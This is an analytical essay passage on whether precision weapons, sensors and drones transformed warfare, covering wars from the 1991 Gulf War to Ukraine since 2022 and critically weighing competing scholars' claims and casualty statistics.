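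The runs also give some support to believers in technology, which Biddle acknowledged but many people who cite him leave out. Correcting only one mistake barely helped the Iraqis. A defender facing the full American equipment had to avoid both mistakes, and many armies would not.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. This was one battle, fought in a sandstorm that gave thermal sights an unusual range advantage of more than 1,600 metres. The simulated Americans also kept to the same plan, whereas a real commander who met an alert, well-hidden brigade might have stopped and called for artillery and aircraft instead of driving on and losing 50 vehicles.

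### Replies to Biddle

Several critics replied in 1997 in International Security, which had published the article. Thomas Keaney, who had co-written the Survey's summary, thought Biddle gave air power too little credit. His criticism is fair as to emphasis, because counting surviving tanks misses much of what the bombing did. For example, Biddle himself describes how it led crews to shelter away from their tanks.

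Daryl Press questioned whether the victory had required both superior skill and superior technology. The Marines' success with old tanks is a difficult case for Biddle. He argued that the coalition had so many kinds of advanced technology, and the Iraqis made so many kinds of mistakes, that even units with old tanks could find something to exploit. That may be true, but then it is hard to imagine a victory with few casualties over a bad army that would count against his theory.

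His comparison with the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin is stronger. The resident opposing force there fights with simulated Soviet T-72 tanks, the type the Republican Guard used, and almost always beats visiting American units that have the newer M1A1. This highly skilled force has the same disadvantage in tanks as the Iraqis had but gets the opposite result, though it also knows the ground.

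Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts doubted how much a single war could reveal about future ones, and that doubt limits what either side can conclude from the Gulf War. Biddle had conceded that later weapons might make a difference, and in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) he returned to the narrower question of why losses had been so low. His answer to that question is more convincing than either of the simple alternatives. It shows that this victory was poor evidence for a revolution in warfare, but not that a revolution was impossible.

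### How Moscow read the war

Soviet officers also disagreed. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, told the Soviet parliament in February 1991 that Iraq's air defences had mostly failed and that the Soviet Union would have to review its own. Others blamed the Iraqi crews, which also protected the reputation of their Soviet weapons. GAO found that the Iraqi system had been designed for limited attacks from Iran or Israel and could not track a raid on this scale. That gives some support to those who defended the weapons, but it also means that better crews could not have fixed the problem.

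General Vladimir Slipchenko, a Russian military theorist, went furthest, treating the war as the start of a new generation of "non-contact" warfare in which long-range precision strikes would defeat a country without any need to occupy it. He kept the boldest part of the Soviet forecast but dropped the armoured divisions that were supposed to follow the missiles. His conclusion is strange, because 38 days of bombing had failed to move the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Marshal Akhromeev had better grounds for expecting a capable opponent to find countermeasures, although Iraq had hardly tried any.

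### The forecasts as of 1991

The coalition had some of the forecast technology in working form: stealth aircraft, laser-guided bombs and a radar that could follow columns of vehicles. It did not have the automated system with a 6-to-10-minute cycle that Soviet theorists had described.

No country had fielded the weapons widely. Of about 1,600 combat aircraft in the war, only 229 American aircraft could guide a laser-guided bomb to its target, and few other countries had anything similar.

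The new weapons changed the results of battles. They helped the coalition win control of the air within a week and made the Iraqi army much easier to defeat. It remains uncertain how much of this came from precision and how much from numbers, flat desert and Iraqi mistakes. The stronger Soviet prediction, that non-nuclear strikes could decide a war, failed its first test. Saddam Hussein could still direct his forces when the bombing ended, and the coalition needed tanks and infantry to expel them from Kuwait.

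Older forces were not obsolete. Iraqi prisoners said they had feared the B-52, a bomber from the 1950s, and the slow A-10 attack aircraft more than any other coalition aircraft. Iraq's massed armour was very vulnerable to air attack in open desert, but much of the Republican Guard's armour survived until American tanks destroyed it.

On timing there was little to score, because Colonel Alekseyev's missed deadline was almost the only date that the Soviet forecasters had given.

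## Wars from Kosovo to Nagorno-Karabakh, 1999 to 2020

In 1991 the coalition could hit most of the targets it found, but it struggled to find moving targets and to tell what it had destroyed. Later wars tested whether better sensors, networks and drones had solved these two problems.

### Kosovo: where were the wrecks?

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from March 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanians. Estimates of what the aircraft hit on the ground differ greatly.

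| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Draft ground survey, printed by Newsweek in 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Yugoslav army | 13 | 6 | 27 |

The 14 in the survey row covers only tanks. A minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, adds 12 self-propelled guns, for a total of 26 wrecks, compared with NATO's 93 successful strikes. Newsweek alleged that the Air Force had suppressed the survey. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replied that the document was a working draft by one part of the survey team.

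The two numbers measure different things. NATO's analysts accepted a pilot's claim only if a second source, such as cockpit video or a satellite picture, supported it, and they rejected about half the claims. But a "successful strike" meant only that a weapon had apparently hit a valid target, so the count could include a vehicle that lost a track and drove again the next day.

People still disagree about the other 67. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by Rebecca Grant, who had advised the Air Force on the analysis, points out that the survey team began work only in July, after the 20 June deadline for Yugoslav forces to leave. Those forces had brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to carry away tanks. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army, casts doubt on this account. The survey team visited almost every reported site and saw no drag marks, and the departing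 units looked largely undamaged. Near Mount Pastrik, where a pilot had reported destroying quite a few vehicles, the team found no wreckage.

Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed only nine fewer tanks in 2000 than in 1999, but 14 wrecked tanks were found in Kosovo, so the declarations cannot be a complete record of losses. RAND's conclusion that few vehicles were destroyed still looks more likely than Grant's, because Grant's depends on the Yugoslavs having removed most of the wrecks. General Wesley Clark estimated that there were 350 tanks in Kosovo. The 26 wrecks equal about 7% of that force and the 93 strikes about 27%, but these shares are rough because both counts include self-propelled guns.

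The causes were much the same as in the hunt for Scuds. Clouds covered at least half the sky 72% of the time. Pilots had to stay at medium altitude and positively identify each target, and Yugoslav units often moved before an aircraft arrived. The units could also scatter under trees and in villages, because no strong ground army forced them to gather and fight. Clark, NATO's commander, argued that hiding had made them ineffective. But in April they carried out large-scale ethnic cleansing, which does not require massed tanks, with little hindrance.

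Yugoslavia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, nevertheless gave in. NATO had also been bombing fixed targets such as the electricity grid, so it could win without destroying the army. The campaign therefore did not prove that aircraft could defeat an army.

### Afghanistan: what the sensors missed

In late 2001, small teams of American special forces in Afghanistan chose targets for precision bombs while local allies did most of the ground fighting. At first the Taliban, who ruled the country, stood on ridge tops in plain view. On 21 October, American observers at Bishqab spotted their positions from 8 to 10 kilometres away.

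MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) describes the chain at its best. One night a pilot noticed flashing lights in the mountains and told the special forces' "webmaster", who passed the report across a secure network. A nearby team identified a Taliban convoy, and within minutes a Navy aircraft had bombed both ends of it. John Arquilla, an expert on unconventional warfare, told the story and saw it as proof of military transformation. It is one anecdote, and trucks on a mountain road are easy to trap.

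The defenders adapted within weeks by smearing mud on their vehicles and digging covered trenches. South of Kandahar in December, al-Qaeda fighters moved along dry stream beds and got within 100 to 200 metres of American and allied troops before anyone detected them.

The hardest test came in March 2002 with Operation Anaconda, an attempt to trap al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley. Commanders pointed every available surveillance system at an area of about ten kilometres by ten. Admiral Owens had expected that by 2015 they would see an area more than a thousand times as large almost perfectly. The sensors found fewer than half of the enemy positions that the Americans eventually identified, and the true share may be lower because some positions may never have been found.

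Intelligence about the enemy's numbers was also poor. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the operation's final orders put the enemy at 125 to 200 fighters, although Central Command had estimated several hundred or even 1,000 in the wider region. The Americans expected to outnumber the enemy seven to one but found the two sides about equal. Their commander, Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, later said, "We only probably had about 50 percent of the intelligence right."

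If sensors find half of the positions, even perfect bombing can destroy no more than half before the infantry arrives. Overhanging rock hid some fighters from above, while others wore herdsmen's robes or stayed off the radio. Soldiers found most of the remaining positions by advancing until someone shot at them. Eight Americans died and more than 50 were wounded. The Americans still won the battle, with heavy air support.

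### Iraq: the bombs arrived and the information did not

By Watts's figures, the air campaign against Iraq in 2003 used fewer than 28,000 munitions, about 65% of them guided, compared with 8% in 1991. That works out to roughly 18,000 guided weapons in each war, while the number of unguided ones dropped from more than 210,000 to about 10,000. Better accuracy explains only part of this drop, because Iraq's army was much weaker in 2003 and the fighting ended sooner.

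Satellite-guided bombs had also removed one of the main weaknesses of the 1991 and 1999 air campaigns, because they work through cloud and dust. During a sandstorm in late March, an American radar aircraft detected a Republican Guard unit on the move, and bombers attacked it without needing to see it.

So at least one country had fielded precision weapons widely and could use them in bad weather. But as Marshall argued, beating Iraq could not show how these weapons would perform against an equal. The Iraqis launched no air attacks, and the American headquarters, airfields, satellites and radar aircraft worked almost undisturbed. In a war between equals, each side would try to destroy these parts of the other's forces from the first day, and either might run out of guided weapons while targets remained.

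The network had serious trouble even without such an enemy. On 2 April, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates, code-named Objective Peach, about 30 kilometres from Baghdad. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. He received one intelligence report, of a single Iraqi brigade coming from the airport. That night three brigades attacked, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. "We got nothing until they slammed into us," Marcone told MIT Technology Review. An attack by massed forces should have been easy to detect.

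The military's *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* treats the same battle as a success for networking. It also relies on an interview with Marcone, who called the report of the single brigade "the best intelligence that I received during the war". The case study concentrates on Blue Force Tracker, which descended from the network tested at Fort Irwin and showed American positions on a screen in Marcone's tank. He saw on it that the brigade due to relieve him had left its planned route and then turned back. He worked out that it would not arrive before morning and moved his companies into defensive positions in time for the attack.

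These accounts are compatible, because enemy vehicles do not broadcast their positions. Marcone's men won a lopsided victory, mainly because they had better training and equipment, as well as artillery and air support. Against a more capable attacker, their lack of information about the enemy could have been disastrous.

Other front-line units had the same problem. RAND researchers found what one of them, Walter Perry, called a "digital divide". Headquarters at division level and above had an adequate picture, while commanders at the front complained of "terrible situational awareness". The radio relays that carried images and other large files worked only when stationary, but the army was racing towards Baghdad. One brigade's computers locked up for 10 to 12 hours at a time. In three cases, Iraqis attacked vehicles that had stopped to download intelligence about the enemy. Some headquarters,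 however, received so much data that they had to stop accepting it. Vego had described a similar problem in the Soviet forces of the 1980s, where information failed to get down to commanders.

The network served aircraft much better. Arthur Cebrowski, by then head of the Pentagon's transformation office, pointed out that more than half of the air sorties took off without a target and received one in flight. That was a large improvement on the two-day planning cycle of 1991. Cebrowski also argued that the failures on the ground were no reason to keep heavy armour, because tanks need long supply convoys that an enemy can attack. This is a fair criticism, but a lightly armoured force needs good information even more, and the soldiers who most needed it were not getting it.

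### Lebanon: large rockets and small ones

In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a border ambush, and Israel responded with a campaign that lasted 34 days. In 34 minutes before dawn on 13 July, Israeli aircraft destroyed more than 50 launchers for longer-range rockets. Lambeth (2012), in *Israel's Second Lebanon War Reconsidered*, writes that Israel destroyed most of Hezbollah's long- and medium-range rockets that first night. Later, aircraft repeatedly destroyed multiple-barrel launchers within minutes after they fired. This was real progress over 1991, when not a single mobile Scud launcher was confirmed destroyed.

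But most of the 4,000 or so rockets that Hezbollah fired were small, short-range Katyushas, hidden within 20 kilometres of the border. Hezbollah fired at least 100 rockets on 22 of the war's 34 days and 220 on the last day, almost twice the daily average. About 5,000 Israeli strike missions had not stopped the rockets, which killed 53 civilians.

The ground fighting was just as hard. Armed Forces Journal's *Lessons from Lebanon* reports that Hezbollah's strongest bunkers withstood Israeli precision weapons. Israeli soldiers described defenders who stayed put and fought for hours, which guerrillas rarely do. At one hilltop outpost, about 20 held out for 12 hours until Israeli troops killed them all. In the Saluqi valley, guided missiles hit 11 tanks in an Israeli column, and 12 soldiers died. Israel lost 119 soldiers in all, and Hezbollah lost an estimated 650 to 750 fighters. Most civilians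 had already fled the villages where the ground battles took place, so the defenders there hid in buildings and terrain rather than in crowds.

Two studies trace Israel's difficulties to lessons from different earlier wars. *The 2006 Lebanon War* argues that Israel's leaders had learned from Kosovo to expect victory from the air with few casualties. *Israel's Second Lebanon War* compares their strategy with the American one in Afghanistan, and points out that Israel faced a better-armed enemy and had no local ally to do the ground fighting. Both explanations are plausible. Milošević had a state's power stations and government to protect, whereas Hezbollah could keep firing as long as it had rockets and people to launch them. In Afghanistan, the local allies' advance forced hidden defenders to reveal themselves.

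The war tested more than aircraft, because Israel also used heavy artillery fire, raids and, from the end of July, a ground operation by about 10,000 soldiers, which it expanded in the last days of the war. Precision weapons worked well against targets that Israel had located in advance and against launchers big enough to spot. They were less effective against the small rockets, which were also the cheapest to replace.

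### Nagorno-Karabakh and the argument over drones

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan took 44 days to recapture much of Nagorno-Karabakh, a region then under Armenian control. Its videos of drones destroying tanks convinced many people that warfare had changed. A German military institute concluded that Germany's forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against such an opponent.

Researchers identified more than 180 Armenian tanks destroyed or captured, along with many guns, rocket launchers and air-defence systems, counting only losses visible in photographs and videos. The count is good evidence of how much equipment Armenia lost, but weaker evidence of which weapons destroyed it, because drones film their own attacks, artillery usually does not, and Azerbaijan chose which videos to publish. Drones also found targets for the artillery, so it can be hard to attribute a loss to one or the other.

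Armenia's weak air defence explains much of Azerbaijan's success. Many of Armenia's systems were old Soviet ones that could not reach the Turkish-made TB2, a medium-sized drone that flies for many hours at medium altitude. But Azerbaijan also had stronger forces overall and Turkish help with reconnaissance and electronic warfare. Its special forces infiltrated behind Armenian lines, and its infantry took the key town of Shusha in close combat. Because the two sides differed in so many ways, we cannot tell from this war alone how much each difference mattered.

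Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes by comparing Nagorno-Karabakh with the wars in Libya and Syria. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, published in International Security, they tested the common claims that drones favour the attacker, help the weaker side and make close combat unnecessary. Their theory is that since the 1960s air warfare has been a contest between aircraft trying to hide and air defences trying to find them, with each improvement on one side prompting a response from the other. They argue that drones have become part of this contest without ending it. The theory extends Biddle's argument about cover and skill on the ground to air warfare, though technology matters more in the air.

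They chose wars in which many people thought drones had been decisive, so these cases should have favoured that view. Libya gives the clearest evidence, because the air defences there changed while the drones stayed much the same.

In 2019 the forces of General Khalifa Haftar were trying to capture Tripoli. Their Russian-made Pantsir air-defence vehicles soon forced the Tripoli government to stop flying its TB2 drones. In November Turkey sent the government anti-aircraft missiles and powerful jammers. The missiles shot down Haftar's drones, the jammers disrupted the Pantsirs' radars, and the government's drones returned and helped to break the siege. In May 2020 Haftar's crews responded by switching off their radars and aiming with optical sensors. They shot down several more drones, but too late to affect the result. The government still relied on ground troops, and by that summer Turkey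 had brought in some 15,000 Syrian fighters.

Calcara and colleagues report that the Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. These losses disprove the idea that drones can operate freely, but they do not show that drones were a poor weapon. By the figures in a note to their article, 16 of the losses came in the first half of 2020, when the government was winning. A commander may also accept losing a drone to hit a target that would not justify risking a pilot.

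A later article, *The drone revolution?*, objects that the debate sorts analysts into believers and sceptics with little room in between. This seems right, because drones could be very important even if the three strong claims that Calcara and colleagues reject are all false. The conclusion that drones do not transform war "by themselves" would also have surprised few of the Soviet theorists. Turkey's combination of drones, jammers and missiles in Libya was arguably a small reconnaissance-strike complex, and to that extent it supports part of their forecast.

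The argument also covers only one kind of drone. The 2022 article deals with models weighing more than 600 kilograms. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) restates the argument, again for armed medium-altitude drones like the TB2 and the American Reaper. The evidence from Libya is of little use for judging small drones, which cost a few hundred dollars each, because an army can afford to lose thousands of them but not thousands of the larger models.

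### Which lessons survived the next war

Each war produced a confident lesson, and later fighting soon tested it.

| War | Confident lesson | What later fighting showed |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | Bombing alone can make an enemy give in | Hezbollah was still firing rockets on the last day of the 2006 war |
| Afghanistan | Special forces, precision bombs and local allies can replace a large army | The method depends on allies who can fight, and Israel had none in Lebanon |
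| Iraq | Good information can replace armour and numbers | By late 2004 roadside bombs were a leading cause of American deaths in Iraq, many of them in light vehicles |
| Lebanon | Trained infantry in prepared positions can withstand precision weapons | Prepared positions in the mountains did not save the Armenians from drones and artillery |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Medium-sized drones can defeat an army that relies on tanks | In Ukraine, these drones faced much stronger air defences |

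Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who estimated a 90% chance that Russia would shoot down a Gray Eagle, another large American drone.

None of the lessons was baseless, but people applied them to enemies and places that differed in important ways from the original ones. A narrower lesson held up better. In all five wars, precision weapons were very effective against visible targets and much less effective against those that stayed hidden. This supports the hiding-and-finding argument, but it does not show which side will be ahead in the next war. Cheap drones that can search a trench from a few metres away might have found many of the positions that sensors missed in the Shah-i-Kot valley.

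Krepinevich's worst case from 1992 was also a good forecast. His "streetfighter", who hides among civilians and draws out the war, resembles Hezbollah and the Iraqi insurgents much more closely than it resembles the armies Ogarkov had in mind.

Failure in a one-sided war is stronger evidence than success, as it is in trials held under favourable conditions. If American sensors missed half the positions in a small valley where the enemy had no aircraft and could do little to jam them, the same sensors would probably have done worse against a stronger opponent.

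These wars were also too short or too unequal to show what happens when both sides can copy each other's weapons. CNAS (2024), an American research institute, found that drones had given neither Russia nor Ukraine a decisive advantage, partly because useful innovations soon spread to the enemy.

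## Ukraine since 2022: faster strikes, drone casualties and a slow front

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a long war between two large armies that both have precision weapons and quickly copy each other. The forecasters had not yet seen a war like this. Both sides can now find and hit almost anything that moves near the front, but neither can advance far.

### From scout drone to strike

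When a Russian supply truck drives towards the front, a Ukrainian scout drone may spot it and send video to a command post. Officers there check the video against Delta, which Zagorodnyuk describes as a shared digital picture built from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic intelligence and soldiers' reports. They then choose a weapon, such as a howitzer, an FPV drone or a larger bomber drone that drops heavier munitions, usually at night. The scout drone stays overhead so the weapon's crew can correct their aim and see what they have hit. Drones supply 86% of Ukrainian targeting data, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study.

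Russian forces work in much the same way. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes how they usually attacked a Ukrainian gun in 2024. Artillery first shelled the position to keep the crew under cover. Operators then sent Lancet attack drones one after another until one hit. If none did, a scout drone might mark the gun with a laser for a guided shell.

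Near the front, this chain now works well at the steps that failed against Scuds in 1991 and Yugoslav tanks in 1999. After visiting Ukrainian units, Watling reported in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) that drone operators see far more targets than they can hit, so the weak step is now often the strike. Damage assessment has improved less than the videos suggest. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims implied, because crews recover and repair many that were hit.

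### Minutes, hours and days

Few strike times have been published, and most are anecdotes. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that in the smaller war in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and 2015, Russian units routinely struck within minutes of finding a target, roughly as Soviet theorists had wanted. Russian units did much worse in 2022. Although one Ukrainian battery came under fire while it was still setting up, other soldiers remembered a delay of nearly three hours between detection and shelling.

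The earlier success came in a small area that Russia could fill with sensors, using compact units with extra guns and scouts, but the method did not work along a front many times as long. Russian gunners relied on mass fire instead, and a journalist saw them fire 480 rockets at one position. They did much better against targets they had located beforehand. Captured maps showed the positions of Ukraine's 59th Brigade, and an early bombardment destroyed half its vehicles.

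Zagorodnyuk gives no measurements for his current figure of minutes, sometimes seconds. Minutes is believable for a mortar or a nearby drone. Seconds makes sense only if the weapon is already overhead, because an FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs three minutes to cover five kilometres. A Lancet may take tens of minutes to reach a distant target, so a scout drone with four hours' endurance keeps the target in view.

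Long-range strikes take much more planning. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find gaps of four to eight days between waves of Russian missiles and drones, and little sign that Russia plans them faster than before, though each plan now covers a longer wave. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition produced its air plans in about two days, but the Russian gaps may partly reflect the time needed to collect enough weapons.

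### How deep the danger goes

Watling describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian forces can systematically attack Russian troops, but most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions, on either side. Further back, the threat comes more from bomber drones, mines, artillery and Lancets.

In CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, a researcher who visited in October 2025 calls vehicle movement "difficult to impossible" within 15 kilometres of the front. Infantry have to walk the last 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. But Ukrainian units still use armoured carriers in assaults and send robots forward with supplies at night.

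Ukraine's drone campaign has tripled the depth of this belt, the "kill zone", in some areas, according to a report by Bowman. The war newsletter Trench Art (2026) wrote in February that Russia might have the advantage in a second zone behind the Ukrainian front. Ukraine was also striking further behind the front. ISW, the American Institute for the Study of War, counted 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January, 61 in February and 115 in March, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026). It counted only strikes it could locate from published evidence, so the true numbers are probably higher.

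Drones can change how an army moves by hitting only a few vehicles, an effect that a count of wrecked trucks would mostly miss. In ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, a Ukrainian soldier says that Russian drones were striking two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk in July 2025. That was enough to make the troops carry their supplies in on foot.

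### How many drones

By Molloy's figures, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. That is a 900-fold increase, not the 900% she reports. Ukrainian officials put the 2024 total for drones of all kinds at roughly two million. Small Wars Journal's *How the United States is Learning from Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 4 million and the plan for 2026 at 7 million.

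Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million in the year, which is little more than half of the output she gives. Training, stockpiles and faulty drones might explain the gap, which is a reason not to treat production as a measure of combat use. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* gives a higher estimate of 10,000 a day, or about 300,000 a month.

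### Which weapons cause the casualties

Artillery caused most casualties until at least mid-2023, and drones have caused most since about the start of 2025. The best-known figures come from *Drone Wars*, published by the British newsletter The Reset. Later figures appear in the Kyiv Independent and in The Spectator Australia's *The drone delusion* (2026).

| Period | Share of casualties | Whose | Source |
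|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Russian firepower, mainly artillery: over 70% | Ukrainian | Kaushal and Cranny-Evans |
| Summer 2023 | Artillery: 90% | Not specified | The Reset |
| About the start of 2025 | Drones: 70–80% | Not specified | The Reset |
| Mid-2025 | Drones: 60–70% | Both sides | War on the Rocks |
| 2026 | Drones: over 80% | Russian | Zagorodnyuk |
| 2026 | Small drones: about 80% | Both sides | Kyiv Independent |
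| March 2026 | Drones: 96% | Russian | The Spectator Australia |

The direction of the change is clear, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from a medical study, while most of the later ones probably go back to Ukrainian officers and officials, so the seven rows are not independent measurements. Drones also film what they hit, and Ukraine rewards units for hits they can show on video, whereas a soldier killed by a shell in a wood may never be counted. That bias probably inflates the 96% figure.

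### A share is not a rate

A rise in the share of casualties caused by drones does not by itself show that a war has become deadlier. Suppose an army loses 1,000 soldiers a day, and the drones' share rises from 10% to 80%. If the total stays the same, drone casualties rise from 100 to 800 and all others fall from 900 to 200. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* offers the drones' share as evidence of how terrible they are, but it also says that casualties are "as high as ever", which does not mean they have risen.

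By the Ukrainian General Staff's count, Russia lost about 700 soldiers a day in 2023 and about 1,500 a day at the end of 2024. Losses roughly doubled while drones were taking over more of the fighting, but Russia also spent much of 2023 defending and most of 2024 attacking, and attackers usually lose more.

Since then, drones' share of Russian casualties has risen because other weapons are hitting fewer soldiers, while the number hit by drones has hardly changed. The Spectator Australia's figure of 35,000 Russian casualties in March 2026 works out at about 1,130 a day, of which drones caused about 1,080. If drones caused 70 to 80% of the 1,500 daily casualties in late 2024, they were already causing between 1,050 and 1,200 a day. The comparison is rough because the two counts may use different definitions of a casualty.

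Zagorodnyuk also claims that drone units cause over 80% of enemy casualties with 20% of the personnel. He gives no source for the 20%, which looks too high for the armed forces as a whole. President Volodymyr Zelensky put their size at 880,000 people in January 2025. A fifth of that is 176,000, so at 200,000 drones a month, each person in a drone unit would account for little more than one drone a month. That is very few, even allowing for technicians and for reconnaissance drones that fly many times. The 20% may be about right for brigades at the front.

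If both percentages were correct, a soldier in a drone unit would cause 16 times as many casualties as a soldier elsewhere. But moving infantry into drone units might not multiply Russian losses, because infantry hold the positions that keep the enemy away from the pilots, and they force attackers into the open, where drones can hit them.

### How often FPV drones fail

In fieldwork published by RUSI in February 2025, Watling and Nick Reynolds found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. A veteran's account in War on the Rocks that June was slightly more favourable. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite it as reporting that 43% of missions hit their targets, jamming defeated about 31%, and another 10% failed because the drone did not explode.

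A pilot can make up for a low success rate by sending more drones. At a 43% success rate, four drones give about a 90% chance of at least one hit. At 20%, reaching that chance takes ten. Controlling drones through fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, though the cables cause other problems. If the jammed drones had done as well as the rest, the veteran's success rate would have risen from 43% to 62%.

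A drone that hits an armoured vehicle may also fail to destroy it. Watling reports that a suitably modified vehicle can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. At a 43% hit rate, landing 10 to 15 hits would take 23 to 35 drones. The ten drones that Milley and Schmidt thought could immobilise a tank would score about four hits. At $500 each, even 35 drones cost only $17,500, which is still less than the price of the vehicle, but the attack takes more pilots and time than the famous videos suggest.

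Kaushal and Cranny-Evans contrast the FPV's record with the 99% reliability of a standard American shell. That comparison is unfair to the drone, because the 99% counts shells that work, whether or not they hit anything. The shell also arrives quickly, carries more explosive and works in bad weather, which grounds FPV drones. Senior drone officers told Watling that Ukraine used FPVs very inefficiently because it lacked alternatives.

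### Biddle's comparison with the world wars

In August 2023, when artillery still caused most of the casualties, Stephen Biddle made the best-known case against a revolution in warfare. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he accepts that armies must keep adapting but finds no sharp break with the past. His longer Foreign Affairs article (reposted by Vandenbroeck) compares aircraft losses in Ukraine with those in the Second World War. In nearly a year and a half, Ukraine had lost at least 68 aircraft, more than a third of its pre-war fleet, and Russia had lost more than 80 of 2,204, or about 4%. In 1943 alone, the German air force lost 251% of the aircraft it had at the start of the year, which was possible only because factories kept replacing them.

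Biddle makes the same argument about tanks. Heavy tank losses were normal long before attack drones existed, and he points out that few people called tanks obsolete in 1918 or 1944. At Amiens in August 1918, the British began with more than 400 tanks and had six fit for action on the fifth day, although many of the others had broken down.

For soldiers, his comparison fits later data well. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had more than 700,000 troops at the front. A monthly loss of 35,000 would be about 5% of them. British and imperial forces in France, with roughly 1.5 million men, lost about half a million in the second half of 1916, or between 5 and 6% a month. Both estimates are rough, but a soldier's chance of becoming a casualty seems to have been similar. Weapons improved over the intervening century, but modern troops spread out far more, which offsets much of that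 improvement.

The comparison works less well for tanks after 2023. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. In the first 24 days of August 2025, Watling reports, it detected 23 within 70 kilometres of the whole front. A loss rate does not measure this drop, because a tank that stays hidden is not lost. The armies of 1918 and 1944 lost tanks heavily but kept attacking with hundreds at a time. Russia has since used more armour again, in deliberate attacks rather than routinely, so the drop was not permanent.

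### How far the front has moved

Russian columns reached the edge of Kyiv within days of the invasion, and in September 2022 Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region in a few weeks, but Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed to break through. In *Innovation and Adaptation*, Bolton and Nagl (2026) describe 2024 as a year of minimal territorial gains, despite the greatest losses of life and equipment in Europe since the Second World War. The quickest Russian advance that spring, near Vovchansk, covered about six kilometres in a sector Ukraine had hardly defended.

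In 2025 Russia took roughly 5,000 square kilometres, a little under 1% of Ukraine. Spread evenly along the 1,100-kilometre front that Trench Art describes, this is about 4.5 kilometres in a year, or 12 metres a day. A person could walk the year's average advance in an hour, so Trench Art overstates the speed when it says the Russians were struggling to advance faster than a walking pace. The advance varied widely along the front, much of which did not move at all.

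### Three explanations for the deadlock

Zagorodnyuk blames the new weapons, which hit massed troops before they meet the enemy's infantry. He expects the same in other wars. If Russia attacked NATO, he thinks small groups would infiltrate while drones cut off the battlefield, and Western control of the air at high altitude would not make the ground safe.

The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly. By the summer of 2023 the front had already stopped moving much, and artillery was still causing 90% of casualties by The Reset's figure. Attack drones were not yet dominant, so they cannot have created the deadlock. Minefields and trenches contributed to it, and scout drones may well have too, since they were already finding targets for the artillery.

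Salinas and LeVay (2026) argue in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* that drones flourish because Russia cannot coordinate its forces or win control of the air. They compare this to medieval cavalry, which in their view dominated because the Roman institutions that trained good infantry had collapsed. They predict that drones would be "deadly nuisances" against a well-led army with strong air power, because it would move fast enough to overrun the pilots' positions and would bomb their supplies.

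In 2025 they had argued that drones were leading a revolution. Their reasons for changing their minds are interesting but not very strong. Salinas, an American army officer, was reading 2,500 years of military history for his doctoral exams and kept finding that institutions mattered more than weapons. They say the war itself had not changed, so their new view rests on historical analogy. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet seen two large forces with modern drones meet on the move.

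The early battles support Salinas and LeVay. Russian tanks outran their supplies and infantry on the road to Kyiv, well before FPV drones were common. But Salinas and LeVay's theory could become impossible to disprove if every army that stalls under drones counts as a bad one. Russia also used some air power. In 2024 it dropped more than 40,000 guided glide bombs, about 109 a day, from aircraft that stayed 40 to 70 kilometres from their targets. The bombs wrecked fixed defences but did not restore movement. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because bombing from that distance falls far short of the air control they have in mind.

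Biddle's explanation is that both sides have adapted. According to a summary by SIWPS, his institute at Columbia University, they have changed their methods in ways that greatly reduce the effect of new equipment. Ukrainian artillery crews, for example, now keep each gun alone under cover, screen it with mesh and rarely fire more than ten rounds at a time. In other wars, he would expect results to vary with skill and with how deep and well prepared the defence is. A good army could still break through a thin or careless defence.

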